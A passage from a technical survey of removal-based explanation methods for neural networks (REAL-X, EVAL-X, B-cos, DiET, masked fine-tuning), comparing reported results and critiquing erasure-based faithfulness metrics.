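| The two informative words | −2λ | −2λ |
| "The" if positive, nothing if negative | −λ/2 | −0.693 − λ/2 |
| None | −0.693 | −0.693 |

With random masks, the selector's best choice is to keep the two informative words as long as λ is below 0.347. Above that, its best choice is to keep no words, which at least makes the failure obvious.

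EVAL-X applies the same idea to evaluation. It trains a separate model on random masks and measures how well that model predicts the label from the features that a method selected. Jethani and colleagues also tested BASE-X, a version of REAL-X with joint training, to check that any improvement came from the random masks and not from other details of the optimisation. The MNIST results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
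|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to roughly chance level for ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X supports the claim that joint training causes the problem. REAL-X also always kept the eleventh feature on the artificial datasets, although on one of them 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

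The exact EVAL-X scores are less reliable than the ordering. During training, the evaluator nearly always receives about half of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, so it has to extrapolate when given only one pixel. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X's evaluations were similar to those from separate models trained on each subset of features, but training a model for every subset of 784 pixels is infeasible. The test also favours REAL-X, whose selector learned from a predictor trained the same way as the evaluator.

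Random masks leave another loophole. Suppose an image contains ten independent weak clues, each of which points to the correct class 60% of the time. A selector that has inferred the class from the rest of the image can nearly always find a clue that agrees and keep only that one. The predictor correctly gives this class a probability of 0.6, so its top class is almost always right and accuracy under EVAL-X is close to 100%, even though each clue is right only 60% of the time. It is worth reporting the predicted probability alongside accuracy, because it would show how weak the selected evidence is.

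Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This suggests that REAL-X's selections contain useful medical evidence, but the radiologists could not judge whether the network used that evidence as they would.

REAL-X's predictor tolerates feature removal by design, at least for masks that resemble its training masks. L2X and INVASE train their predictors only on their own selectors' masks, so these predictors may still be inaccurate on another method's masks.

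### Training a network to output sufficient subsets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a single network to produce both a prediction and an explanation, which is meant to be the smallest subset of features that preserves the predicted class. They prove that finding this subset after training is NP-complete for common neural networks, even when fixed values replace the removed features, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Approximating the smallest size is also hard.

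Their method, sufficient subset training, gives the network two outputs. The first, h₁(x), contains the class probabilities. The second, h₂(x), gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the explanation S consists of the features that score at least a threshold τ. The network then runs again on a copy of the input in which stand-ins z replace everything outside S. The loss is

L = CE( h₁(x), y ) + λ CE( h₁(x_S; z), ŷ ) + ξ ‖h₂(x)‖₁

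Here CE is the cross-entropy and ŷ is the class predicted in the first run. The three terms reward a correct prediction, the same prediction from S alone, and a small S. Without the third term, the network could keep everything.

In Bassan and colleagues' method, z can be a fixed value, a random draw from a distribution, or the result of an adversarial attack that searches for the values most likely to change the prediction. The attack can change the features outside S only by a limited amount. This limit makes sense for safety-critical systems that must withstand small disturbances, but it does not simulate a missing feature. If the network already withstands small changes to every feature, even an empty S counts as sufficient.

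Bassan and colleagues criticise random masking because it leaves open which features to mask and how many, and so may hide critical ones and harm performance. But hiding critical features is how a model learns to become less confident when evidence is missing. Their own masks depend on the input, so if a fixed value replaces the masked features, nothing in their loss prevents the network from choosing differently shaped subsets for different classes and using the shape to identify the class in the second run.

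They report concise and faithful subsets, with predictive performance comparable to that of ordinary models. A small average loss does not guarantee that each subset is sufficient, but if the stand-in for the removed features is fixed, running the network once more can check a given subset. People still use the prediction from the first run, which has access to every feature. That prediction therefore need not be based on S, even though the network learns to tolerate the removals it selects.

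### A learned mask filled with noise

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (August 2026) again uses two separate networks, a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier, and fills the removed regions with noise. It claims a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier, and concludes that the highlighted regions were sufficient for the masked prediction.

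This claim needs two qualifications. The masks have soft edges, so part of a "removed" pixel can remain visible. The noise also has the mean and standard deviation of the original image, so it reveals something about the brightness and contrast of the removed regions.

More importantly, the generator and the classifier train together, as in L2X, and the paper reports no test for masks that encode the class. This may happen less than in L2X, because the sparsity term pulls the mask values towards a target distribution instead of rewarding ever smaller masks, and a smoothness term discourages isolated pixels. But the shape of a large, smooth region can still reveal the class. Evaluating the masks with a classifier trained on random masks, as EVAL-X does, would help to determine whether they encode the class.

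In one experiment that bears indirectly on the question, omitting the loss for classifying masked images reduced accuracy on masked images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 67.19% to 61.26%. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on that loss. But another loss term still trained the network to represent masked and intact images alike, which could also teach it a code.

The paper suggests treating matching predictions for the masked and intact images as support for the explanation. If the predictions differ, something outside the mask mattered. A match is weaker evidence, because the classifier could use the background in the intact image and the object in the masked one and still give the same answer.

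### B-cos networks

B-cos networks produce explanations without removing anything. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the basic operation of a neural network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by a list of weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales the weights to length one, written ŵ, and then computes

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

The cosine measures how closely the weights and the input point in the same direction. With B = 1, the first factor disappears and the unit is linear. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output. The output cannot exceed the length of x, and reaches that length only when the weights align perfectly with the input. Training rewards high scores for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class, so they often look like the object when displayed as an image.

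For any particular input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input aⱼ by a matrix W̃ⱼ(aⱼ). The whole network of L layers then reduces to one matrix:

f(x) = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₁(x) x = W(x) x

The contribution of feature i to class c is W(x)_ci xᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the class's score, so no stand-in is needed.

An exact sum is a weak guarantee on its own, because any function f can be written as W(x)x for a nonzero input x by choosing W(x) = f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖². The B-cos matrix is more informative because it comes from the operations the network performed. But the matrix depends on the input, and the explanation does not show how each feature influenced the matrix.

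A single unit with B = 2 and ŵ = (1, 0) illustrates the difference:

| Input | Cosine | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |

For the input (3, 4), the first feature contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. Yet setting the second feature to 0 raises the output from 1.8 to 3. The second feature had lowered the output by making the input less aligned with the weights, but its contribution does not reflect this. The B-cos explanation correctly breaks down the output for this input, but it does not predict what happens when a feature is missing.

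The design also doesn't make the network tolerate black patches. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel with six values: its red, green and blue levels, and one minus each of these. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which can contribute to a prediction like any other colour. Their training recipe includes no masked images from which the network could learn to ignore black.

### Converting a trained model

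Early B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch, which gave up the main advantage of starting with a trained model. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert existing networks instead. They show that an ordinary image network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B = 1 and added bias terms, which are constants that don't depend on the input. To accept the six-value pixels, they split each weight w in the first layer into w/2 for the original colour channel and −w/2 for its complement. After the usual normalisation, the two halves add up to the original result.

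Arya and colleagues make two further changes that do alter the network. They raise B to 2, which creates the pressure towards alignment, and remove the biases, which would otherwise leave part of the output unexplained. They then fine-tune the network to recover its performance. Making both changes at once worked about as well as making them gradually.

The test of the explanations uses a grid of images from different classes and measures how much of the positive contribution to a class falls on the correct image. A ResNet-18 scored 21.4% before conversion, 47.2% after conversion with its biases left in place, and 87.6% after conversion without them. The method also worked on larger vision transformers and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Like DiET, conversion reuses the trained weights, but its explanations come from the architecture instead of masks, and they describe the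 converted network rather than the original.

Wang and colleagues extended conversion to three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with B = 1.5. They started from a general pretrained model and converted it while fine-tuning it for a task. They tested only text classification, so their results don't show whether the method works for models that generate text.

If B is too large, the model can get worse while its explanations become sparser. In a hate-speech dataset, 49.02% of the test examples containing the word "black" had a positive label. An ordinary BERT classified 52.94% of them as positive, while B-cos BERT classified 56.86% that way with B = 1.5 and 73.53% with B = 2.5. The built-in explanations may help people notice that the model relies on a single word, but they don't prevent that reliance.

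Wang and colleagues also give some evidence on whether conversion helps removal-based explanations. They joined text segments from different classes and measured how much of each class's positive attribution fell on the correct segment. The score itself involves no masking. Attention weights, which are the same for every class, scored 50.

| Explanation | Model | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
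|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | Ordinary BERT | 82.87 | 71.29 | 67.17 |
| Shapley sampling | B-cos BERT | 52.71 | 52.14 | 65.02 |
| LIME | Ordinary BERT | 80.28 | 60.15 | 57.61 |
| LIME | B-cos BERT | 79.30 | 60.03 | 59.14 |
| Built-in | B-cos BERT | 87.92 | 70.27 | 77.57 |

The built-in explanation was the best of these on two datasets and nearly the best on film reviews. But Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values by removing words, became much worse after conversion on two of the three datasets, while LIME hardly changed. It is unclear from the results why conversion affected these two removal-based methods differently, though the choice of stand-in may have contributed. Methods that remove features can therefore work poorly even on an inherently interpretable model. Neither conversion recipe trains on masked inputs, but masked fine-tuning could in principle be combined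 with either, since it mainly changes the training data.

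## Do tuned models yield more faithful explanations?

In the three-feature model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave the wrong feature a better score because they had the same flaw as the explanations they were used to evaluate. A more independent test is to add a known predictive feature to the data, train a classifier on it, and check whether an explanation highlights that feature. Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET this way in 2023, using ResNet-18 classifiers.

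### Finding a planted signal

Each Hard MNIST image has one large handwritten digit at a random position on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise. The label is the large digit, so its pixels are the signal and all other pixels are distractors.

Their other dataset with a planted feature consists of chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". They added a small, barely visible patch of noise at a random position in every normal X-ray, so a classifier could label the images by detecting the patch, without using the lungs. To check that their classifier did this, they moved the patch from the normal images to the pneumonia images. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, which showed that the classifier was relying on the patch alone.

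They scored the explanations by intersection over union (IoU). If B is the set of n signal pixels and A is the set of n pixels that the explanation ranks highest, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. If A and B share k pixels, their union has 2n − k, so an IoU of 0.5 means the explanation covers two thirds of the signal.

| Explanation | Network it explains | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
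|---|---|---|---|
| DiET | Tuned | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| B-cos | B-cos network | 0.465 | Training did not converge |
| FullGrad | Original | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | Original | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | Original | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradients | Original | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SHAP | Original | 0.036 | 0.016 |

DiET found about 90% of the patch on the X-rays, compared with about 69% for FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network. On Hard MNIST the gap was smaller, about 63% compared with 56%, and B-cos did as well as DiET. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer, missed the patch entirely. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the centre of the image.

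The paper reports that, judged by eye, both DiET and FullGrad highlighted the patch perfectly. Part of the gap between 0.821 and 0.528 may therefore come from blurry edges in FullGrad's map rather than from highlighting the wrong place.

The X-ray test also covers only one of the two classes well. A pneumonia image contains no patch, and the evidence for its label is the patch's absence from the whole image, which no small mask can show.

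### Did the tuning help, or the mask search?

DiET explains a tuned network, whereas most of the other methods in the table explain the original. It also searches for a mask, whereas most of the others compute gradients. Either difference could account for DiET's higher scores. Running FullGrad on the tuned network and DiET's mask search on the original could separate the two effects, but Bhalla and colleagues report neither experiment.

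They do report a measurement that helps. They masked the images so that only the planted signal remained and recorded how much each network's output changed, adding up the absolute differences between class probabilities:

| Network | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.107 | 0.0032 |
| Tuned with DiET | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Original with input dropout | 0.167 | 0.0536 |

Tuning reduced the change by about three quarters on both datasets. But the largest possible change is 2, so the original X-ray network barely reacted. There was almost no missingness bias to remove under these masks, yet DiET's lead over FullGrad was largest on the X-rays, so most of that lead probably comes from the mask search. Tuning could still have helped with the many other masks the search tries before the final one.

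Input dropout trains on random masks with the true labels, much like masked fine-tuning. It did worse than no tuning, which seems to contradict the case for random masks. A network with ideal outputs would score zero here, since the signal is still visible and the label is as certain as before. The comparison favours DiET, which trains the network to minimise this same difference under masks that are supposed to keep the signal. Still, the result shows that random masking can fall well short of its theoretical optimum in a small convolutional network.

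The planted answer also describes what is in the data, not necessarily what the network uses. The test with reversed X-rays largely settles this for the original X-ray classifier, but Bhalla and colleagues don't report repeating it on the tuned one. There is no such test for Hard MNIST, where the networks may use only part of each digit. If they do, the scores of 0.461 for DiET and 0.465 for B-cos understate how faithful these explanations are.

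### Networks altered to give misleading gradients

Bhalla and colleagues repeated the test on networks they had altered to mislead gradient-based explanations. An extra term in the training loss pushed the gradients towards an arbitrary pattern in the top left corner of every image, without reducing accuracy.

Under the attack, DiET's IoU hardly changed on Hard MNIST, at 0.454, and fell to 0.631 on the X-rays. FullGrad's fell to 0.333 on Hard MNIST and 0.004 on the X-rays, and Grad-CAM's to 0.040 and 0.000. DiET was clearly more resistant, but again this may be because its mask search depends on how the output responds to large changes in the image, which the attack didn't target, or because the tuning removed the manipulation. An attack aimed at feature removal would be a harder test for DiET.

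### Removing the signal from portraits

The CelebA portraits have no known signal. Bhalla and colleagues sorted them into dark, blonde and grey hair and made glasses more common in the dark-haired class. All the methods except input gradients highlighted the glasses. For blonde hair, only DiET highlighted the hair, while the others highlighted the eyes. For grey hair, DiET also highlighted wrinkles and bow ties, which are plausible clues that the researchers had not added.

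To check these masks, they removed pixels from the tuned network's inputs in three different orders and measured its accuracy:

| Share of image removed | Least important first | Most important first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.1% | 77.2% | 96.5% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 56.9% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 96.7% | 39.2% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 33.9% | 58.7% |

The tuned network clearly relies more on highly ranked pixels. Removing the top 20% of pixels lowers its accuracy far more than removing a random 20%, and the top 20% alone are almost enough for it to predict accurately.

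Bhalla and colleagues conclude that no pixels outside the highlighted regions contain information about the label, but their own results don't support this. Keeping only 20% of the pixels gives 96.0% accuracy, and removing those same pixels still leaves 77.2%. Unless one hair colour dominates the dataset, the other 80% of the image must carry a good deal of information about the label. Hair colour is visible all over the head, so this redundancy is to be expected.

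Accuracy near one third, roughly chance for three equally common classes, doesn't show that the information is gone either. DiET trains the network only on masks that are supposed to keep the signal, so training doesn't constrain its output when the signal is missing. Testing whether the remaining pixels are informative would require training a new network on them.

### Whether the masks encode the class

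DiET's losses allow masks that encode the class instead of showing the evidence for it, as in the one-pixel model. Several of these results suggest that the learned masks don't do this. An arbitrary code would be unlikely to overlap the X-ray patch by 90%, and removing its pixels from an otherwise intact portrait would probably do no more harm than removing random ones.

The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Bhalla and colleagues removed the pixels each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. DiET's explanations did best on the tuned network, but they also generally beat the gradient-based explanations on the original network. The original network had never trained on DiET's masks, so it could not have learned a code contained in them.

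The outline of a mask could still reveal the class, since on Hard MNIST a mask that fits closely around a 3 looks like a 3 whatever is inside it. One could test for this by applying the mask from one image to an image of another class. If the tuned network predicted the class of the image the mask came from, the mask's shape would be revealing the label. Bhalla and colleagues report no such test.

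EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on random masks, would detect an explanation that encodes the label in an arbitrary choice of pixels, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found a way around it in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They used a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews with 92.5% accuracy. To "explain" each prediction, they listed the words in the review most typical of the predicted class in the training data. These lists used nothing from the classifier except the predicted label. EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy from ten such words and 92.4% from a hundred, close enough to the classifier's own accuracy for the lists to pass as genuine explanations.

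Hsia and colleagues call this encoding, but it differs from using an arbitrary full stop to mark a review as positive, because words typical of positive reviews are real evidence for a positive label. EVAL-X correctly counts them as evidence. But the classifier may have relied on other words, so EVAL-X can show that a selection supports the label but not that it explains the model.

### Why the scores often get worse after tuning

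For real text, nobody knows which words a model relied on, so most researchers use erasure scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In 2021, Hase and colleagues compared these scores for BERT-Base models with and without counterfactual training. Their own method, Parallel Local Search, found the best explanations. It starts ten searches from random selections of words, proposes small changes and keeps those that improve the score.

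The table's results are in percentage points. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only the selected words than with the whole text.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model (lower is better) | Sufficiency, tuned model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 | 72.78 | 47.80 |
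| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 | 56.31 | 38.71 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 | 37.72 | 24.07 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 | 39.95 | 26.96 |

Comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets. Sufficiency became much worse on SNLI but changed little on the other four, improving slightly on BoolQ and FEVER. SNLI may differ because Hase and colleagues could remove words from both of its sentences, which leaves the model with much less information. The other four tasks pair a document with a question or claim, and they never removed the question or claim.

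Hase and colleagues interpret the earlier scores as inflated. An ordinary model's confidence changes erratically when words are missing, so a search can easily find a selection of words that happens to push it close to 0% or 100%. Tuning makes such selections rarer. Judging an SNLI pair means comparing two sentences, so it would be surprising if 5% to 50% of the words were enough to preserve the model's confidence.

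The three-feature model shows that a better explanation can get a worse score. Tuning changed the top-ranked feature from the irrelevant x₃ to the correct x₁, but the best comprehensiveness for a single feature fell from 0.905 to 0.453.

The scores of integrated gradients also partly support this interpretation. This method adds up gradients along a path from a fully masked text to the real one and doesn't search for a high score. On SNLI, tuning improved its sufficiency from 43.76 to 32.91 and its comprehensiveness from 34.01 to 43.22, while the search method's scores got worse. That is roughly what one would expect if searching had exploited the ordinary model's erratic reactions. But on the other four datasets in the table, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell as well, so this interpretation can't fully explain the results.

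Comprehensiveness would also fall for a simpler reason. A model trained on fragments learns to use whatever evidence is left, so removing the most important words changes its prediction less. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", a tuned model may stay confident after losing either word. The lower score then reflects a change in how the model uses the text, and the explanation may be no better or worse than before.

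### Why erasure scores cannot rank different models

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show how badly a comparison between models can mislead. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks and explained both with integrated gradients. For each text, they masked the words in order of importance until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is

Fidelity = 1 − (average share of words masked before the prediction changes)

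A text scores zero if the prediction never changes. BERT and RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90.3 and 90.7. But BERT's fidelity was 30.4%, while RoBERTa's was 11.8%.

Most of this gap comes from how often each model changed its prediction, not from the quality of the explanations. RoBERTa kept the same prediction on 86% of the comments no matter how many words were removed, while BERT did so on only 9%. About 91% of the comments in the validation set were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment will hardly ever make it toxic. RoBERTa was therefore right to keep its prediction, but doing so gave it a low score. BERT must have switched to "toxic" on most of the harmless comments as words were removed, which looks like missingness bias, and this gave it the higher score.

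Masking more words in a text does not always lower a classifier's confidence further. In a film review containing the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the classifier's confidence that the review was positive to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. A faithfulness score computed after masking three words would therefore differ from one computed after five.

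Further training can greatly change the fidelity score even when it isn't meant to help the model handle missing words. Crothers and colleagues trained the same classifiers on adversarial texts, which contain small edits meant to cause errors. On ordinary comments from another toxicity dataset, Civil Comments, RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 5.0% to 86.9% after training on one kind of attack. BERT's rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack. These figures come from only about 200 texts per model and dataset, but differences this large are unlikely to be sampling noise.

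Tuning also changes how a model reacts to removal, so a difference in sufficiency or comprehensiveness between the original and tuned models combines that change with any improvement in the explanation. The lower scores in Hase and colleagues' table are therefore weak evidence against tuning, and higher scores would have been equally weak evidence for it.

B-cos and DiET had almost the same IoU on Hard MNIST, but DiET did much better when Bhalla and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels. They attribute the difference to B-cos networks' sensitivity to removal. With 95% of the pixels removed, DiET's accuracy was still 96.6%, and it was 93.7% after tuning on only 1,500 unlabelled images instead of the training set. These figures show that the tuned network tolerates the removal of pixels its explanation ranks low, but not how much better its explanation is than one for a less tolerant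 network.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

Hsia and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the problem by wrapping BERT classifiers in a second model that detects whether an input is an intact text, only the words an explanation selected, or the text without those words. The wrapper returns the original prediction for intact texts, full confidence in the predicted class for the selected words alone, and no confidence in that class for the text without them.

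On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the predictions or explanations for intact reviews. Random explanations reached 0.65 with the wrapper, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without it.

DiET does something milder by training the network to keep its output the same under the masks it selects, which directly rewards sufficiency. Tuning on random masks doesn't reward sufficiency in this way, because the training masks don't depend on any explanation. Random-mask tuning also penalises full confidence when too little evidence is left. Scores from the resulting models are therefore harder to inflate by accident, though a developer who wanted to cheat could still add a wrapper.

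Recent work still optimises erasure scores on untuned networks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a separate masking network to rank pixels while the classifier stays frozen. Its erasure score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as the highest-ranked pixels appear and how quickly it falls as they disappear. The method averaged 0.494 across four ImageNet classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an established method based on random masks.

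The stand-in for removed pixels had a large effect on these scores. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, their method scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blurring, while RISE scored 0.267 and 0.198. The methods ranked in the same order with either stand-in, so such scores may still be useful for comparing explanations of one frozen network. But the masking network had trained with both zeros and blurring, so it could have learned to exploit the classifier's reactions to each.

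### Comparing explanations of the same tuned model

Crothers and colleagues do accept erasure scores for comparing explanations of a single model, and tuning has a clearer benefit for this use. For example, the top-k test distinguished a ResNet-50's own LIME explanation from a random ranking only after Jain and colleagues had retrained the network on masked images.

In their 2024 evaluation, Madsen and colleagues mask the words that an explanation ranks as most important, recompute the explanation on what is left, and repeat until every word is masked. An explanation counts as faithful if the model's performance falls faster than it does under random masking. They report the area between the two performance curves as a percentage of the area for an ideal explanation, which would bring performance down to the fully masked level immediately.

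They compare their results for RoBERTa-base with those of an earlier method, Recursive ROAR, which retrains the model after each round of masking:

| Explanation | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | SST-2, retraining | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input × gradient | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |

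Masked fine-tuning scores higher than the retraining method throughout. Madsen and colleagues cite this as support for their claim that it makes explanations more faithful, though they call the comparison imperfect. The retraining method shares ROAR's weaknesses. A retrained model can adapt to the missing words or infer the label from their positions, which keeps its performance up and makes equally good explanations appear less faithful.

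The paper omits the natural control, which is the same test on a model without masked fine-tuning, because the masked texts would be out-of-distribution for that model and the score would be invalid. This is reasonable, but it means the test can only rank explanations of models that are already tuned, and can't show whether tuning improved the explanations.

Within the tuned models, explanations that mask words did best. On SST-2, leaving out one word at a time scored 171.3, and searching for the most damaging masking order scored 187.3. Scores can exceed 100 because, when an explanation separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, masking can remove only the supporting words and lead the model to the wrong answer. One gradient-based explanation scored −12.2, worse than random masking, so tuning does not make every explanation faithful. The masking methods scored highly partly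 because the test also masks words, and the search directly optimises the test score.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, propose a measure that they consider valid across different networks. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. They then delete each patch in turn and record how far the score for the correct class falls. The measure is the rank correlation between these falls and the importance that the explanation gives each patch. It is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

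Because the metric uses only ranks, a network can't improve its result by making its outputs larger or more confident, as it can with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The random patches also contain no information about the class, and researchers can use the same tuned network to test every explanation method.

The best general-purpose method for a tuned ResNet-50 was a version of integrated gradients, which reached only 0.25. BagNet-33, an interpretable network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, reached 0.797 with its built-in explanation. Part of this advantage comes from the network's simplicity. When the evidence adds up region by region, one number per patch is a good description of the effect of deleting that patch. In a ResNet-50, the effect of a patch depends more on the rest of the image, so even a good summary in 16 numbers may miss much of what the network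 does.

Hesse and colleagues also calculated the score without fine-tuning. The two rankings of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.89, but the top methods differed. Grad-CAM and related methods did best on the untuned network, and versions of integrated gradients did best on the tuned one. Missingness bias can therefore affect which method looks best even when only one patch in 16 is missing. The benchmark can't measure how well explanations work when most of the image is missing. LIME and SHAP make many of their queries on such images, and tuning should matter most there.

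## Does the tuned model still explain the original one?

Tuning changes a network's weights, so it produces a new model. An explanation can be accurate for the tuned model and still be wrong about the original. Suppose a hospital used a classifier to diagnose a patient from a scan last year, and now explains the diagnosis with a tuned copy. The explanation shows which parts of the scan affect the copy's output, but the patient wants to know which parts affected the original diagnosis.

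### Agreement with the original's predictions

Bhalla and colleagues respond to this concern by measuring how often the two networks agree. They treat the original network's predicted labels as correct and compute the tuned network's accuracy against them, both on intact images and on images masked by DiET. They repeat the test with original networks that they had manipulated to give misleading gradients.

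| Original network | Input to the tuned network | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Intact | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary | Masked | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.975 |
| Manipulated | Intact | 0.990 | 1.00 | 0.970 |
| Manipulated | Masked | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.946 |

Tuning changed the labels of about 0.5% of intact portraits for the ordinary networks and 3% for the manipulated one. Anyone with access to both the original and tuned versions of a network can run them on the same image and discard the explanation if the labels differ. The higher rate for the manipulated network matters for audits, because a company under investigation may have a reason to manipulate its model.

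High agreement is weaker evidence that two networks work the same way when both are accurate. The original networks all had a test accuracy above 96%, and any two classifiers that accurate must agree on at least 92% of the images. On the X-rays, the original made no errors, so any other perfect classifier would also have an agreement score of 1.00, whatever features it used.

### Models that agree but use different features

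Two models can make the same predictions while using different features. Suppose that in one hospital's X-rays, every image of a patient with pneumonia shows a shadow on the lungs and a mark from the ward's portable scanner, and no healthy patient's image shows either. Each feature is 1 if present and −1 if absent, and removing it sets it to 0. One model uses only the shadow, and another uses only the mark. Each model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.5 when the feature it uses is removed.

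The two models agree on every real image, but they would part ways if the hospital bought a new scanner. Now take the model that reads the shadow and tune it on random masks. When the shadow is missing and the mark is visible, the best prediction is the one that the mark indicates, so training teaches the model to use the mark. For an image with both features, the probabilities of pneumonia and the Shapley values are:

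| Model | Both kept | Shadow only | Mark only | Neither | Shapley value of shadow | Shapley value of mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the shadow | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the mark | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reads the shadow, then tuned on random masks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The explanation is correct for the tuned model, but it gives half of the credit to the mark, which the original model ignored. Training the tuned model to match the original's outputs instead of the labels makes no difference here, because the mark predicts those outputs just as well. In their 2020 survey of removal methods, Covert and colleagues noted more generally that when a model trains with missing features, the remaining features can convey information about the missing ones.

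DiET would probably not change this particular model. Removing the mark doesn't change the model's output, so the mask search would keep the shadow, and the training loss would already be zero. But if the original also had a missingness bias and removing the mark disturbed its output, the search might keep the mark instead. Training would then teach the model to predict from the mark alone. The loss term that ties the tuned model to the original wouldn't prevent this, because switching from the shadow to the mark changes no prediction on a real image.

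The theorem behind DiET excludes this case by assuming that the signal is non-redundant, but real data are often redundant. Even the X-rays that Bhalla and colleagues used probably violate the assumption. The planted noise patch reveals the label, and the lungs presumably do too, since doctors diagnose pneumonia from them. The tuned network could have switched from the patch to the lungs and still had an agreement of 1.00. It probably did not switch, since its output barely changed when only the patch was visible.

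*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates both parts of the problem on artificial data. It constructs models that agree where the data lie but differ elsewhere, and finds that their Shapley values differ drastically when removed features are replaced without regard to how the features are related. In another test, with two strongly correlated features, Shapley values computed this way always ranked feature 1 first. Shapley values that average over the missing feature given the remaining one ranked feature 2 first for roughly 25% of the data points. Random-mask tuning also targets that average, so a perfectly tuned model would show the same change in ranking.

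### Evidence on whether tuning changes what a model uses

The most direct evidence for DiET is that its masks, when applied to the original network, generally preserved that network's accuracy better than gradient-based explanations did. In the hospital example, this test would detect if the tuned model had switched from the shadow to the mark, because the original's confidence would drop to 0.5 if only the mark remained. If a mask passes the test, it has at least kept enough of the input for the original's prediction, although the original may also have used something outside the mask. Failure is harder to interpret because it could also come from the original's missingness bias.

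Another kind of evidence comes from using a tuned copy to judge explanations of the original model. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tune the copy on randomly masked inputs with the true labels. They then remove some of the features that an explanation of the original ranks highest and measure how far the copy's accuracy falls. They never remove a larger share of the input than they masked during tuning.

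A check of the method added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, producing a series of explanations with a known order of quality. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, scores from the fine-tuned copy put noisy versions of SmoothGrad Squared, a gradient-based explanation, in exactly the right order. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. With the original network instead of the copy, the correlation was −0.81, so noisier explanations tended to score better.

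If the tuned copy relied on pixels entirely unrelated to those the original used, an explanation of the original should not have beaten noisy versions of itself. But the test is too coarse to detect a smaller shift. If the original recognised dogs by their heads and the copy by their bodies, a map centred on the dog would probably still beat noisy versions of itself for both models.

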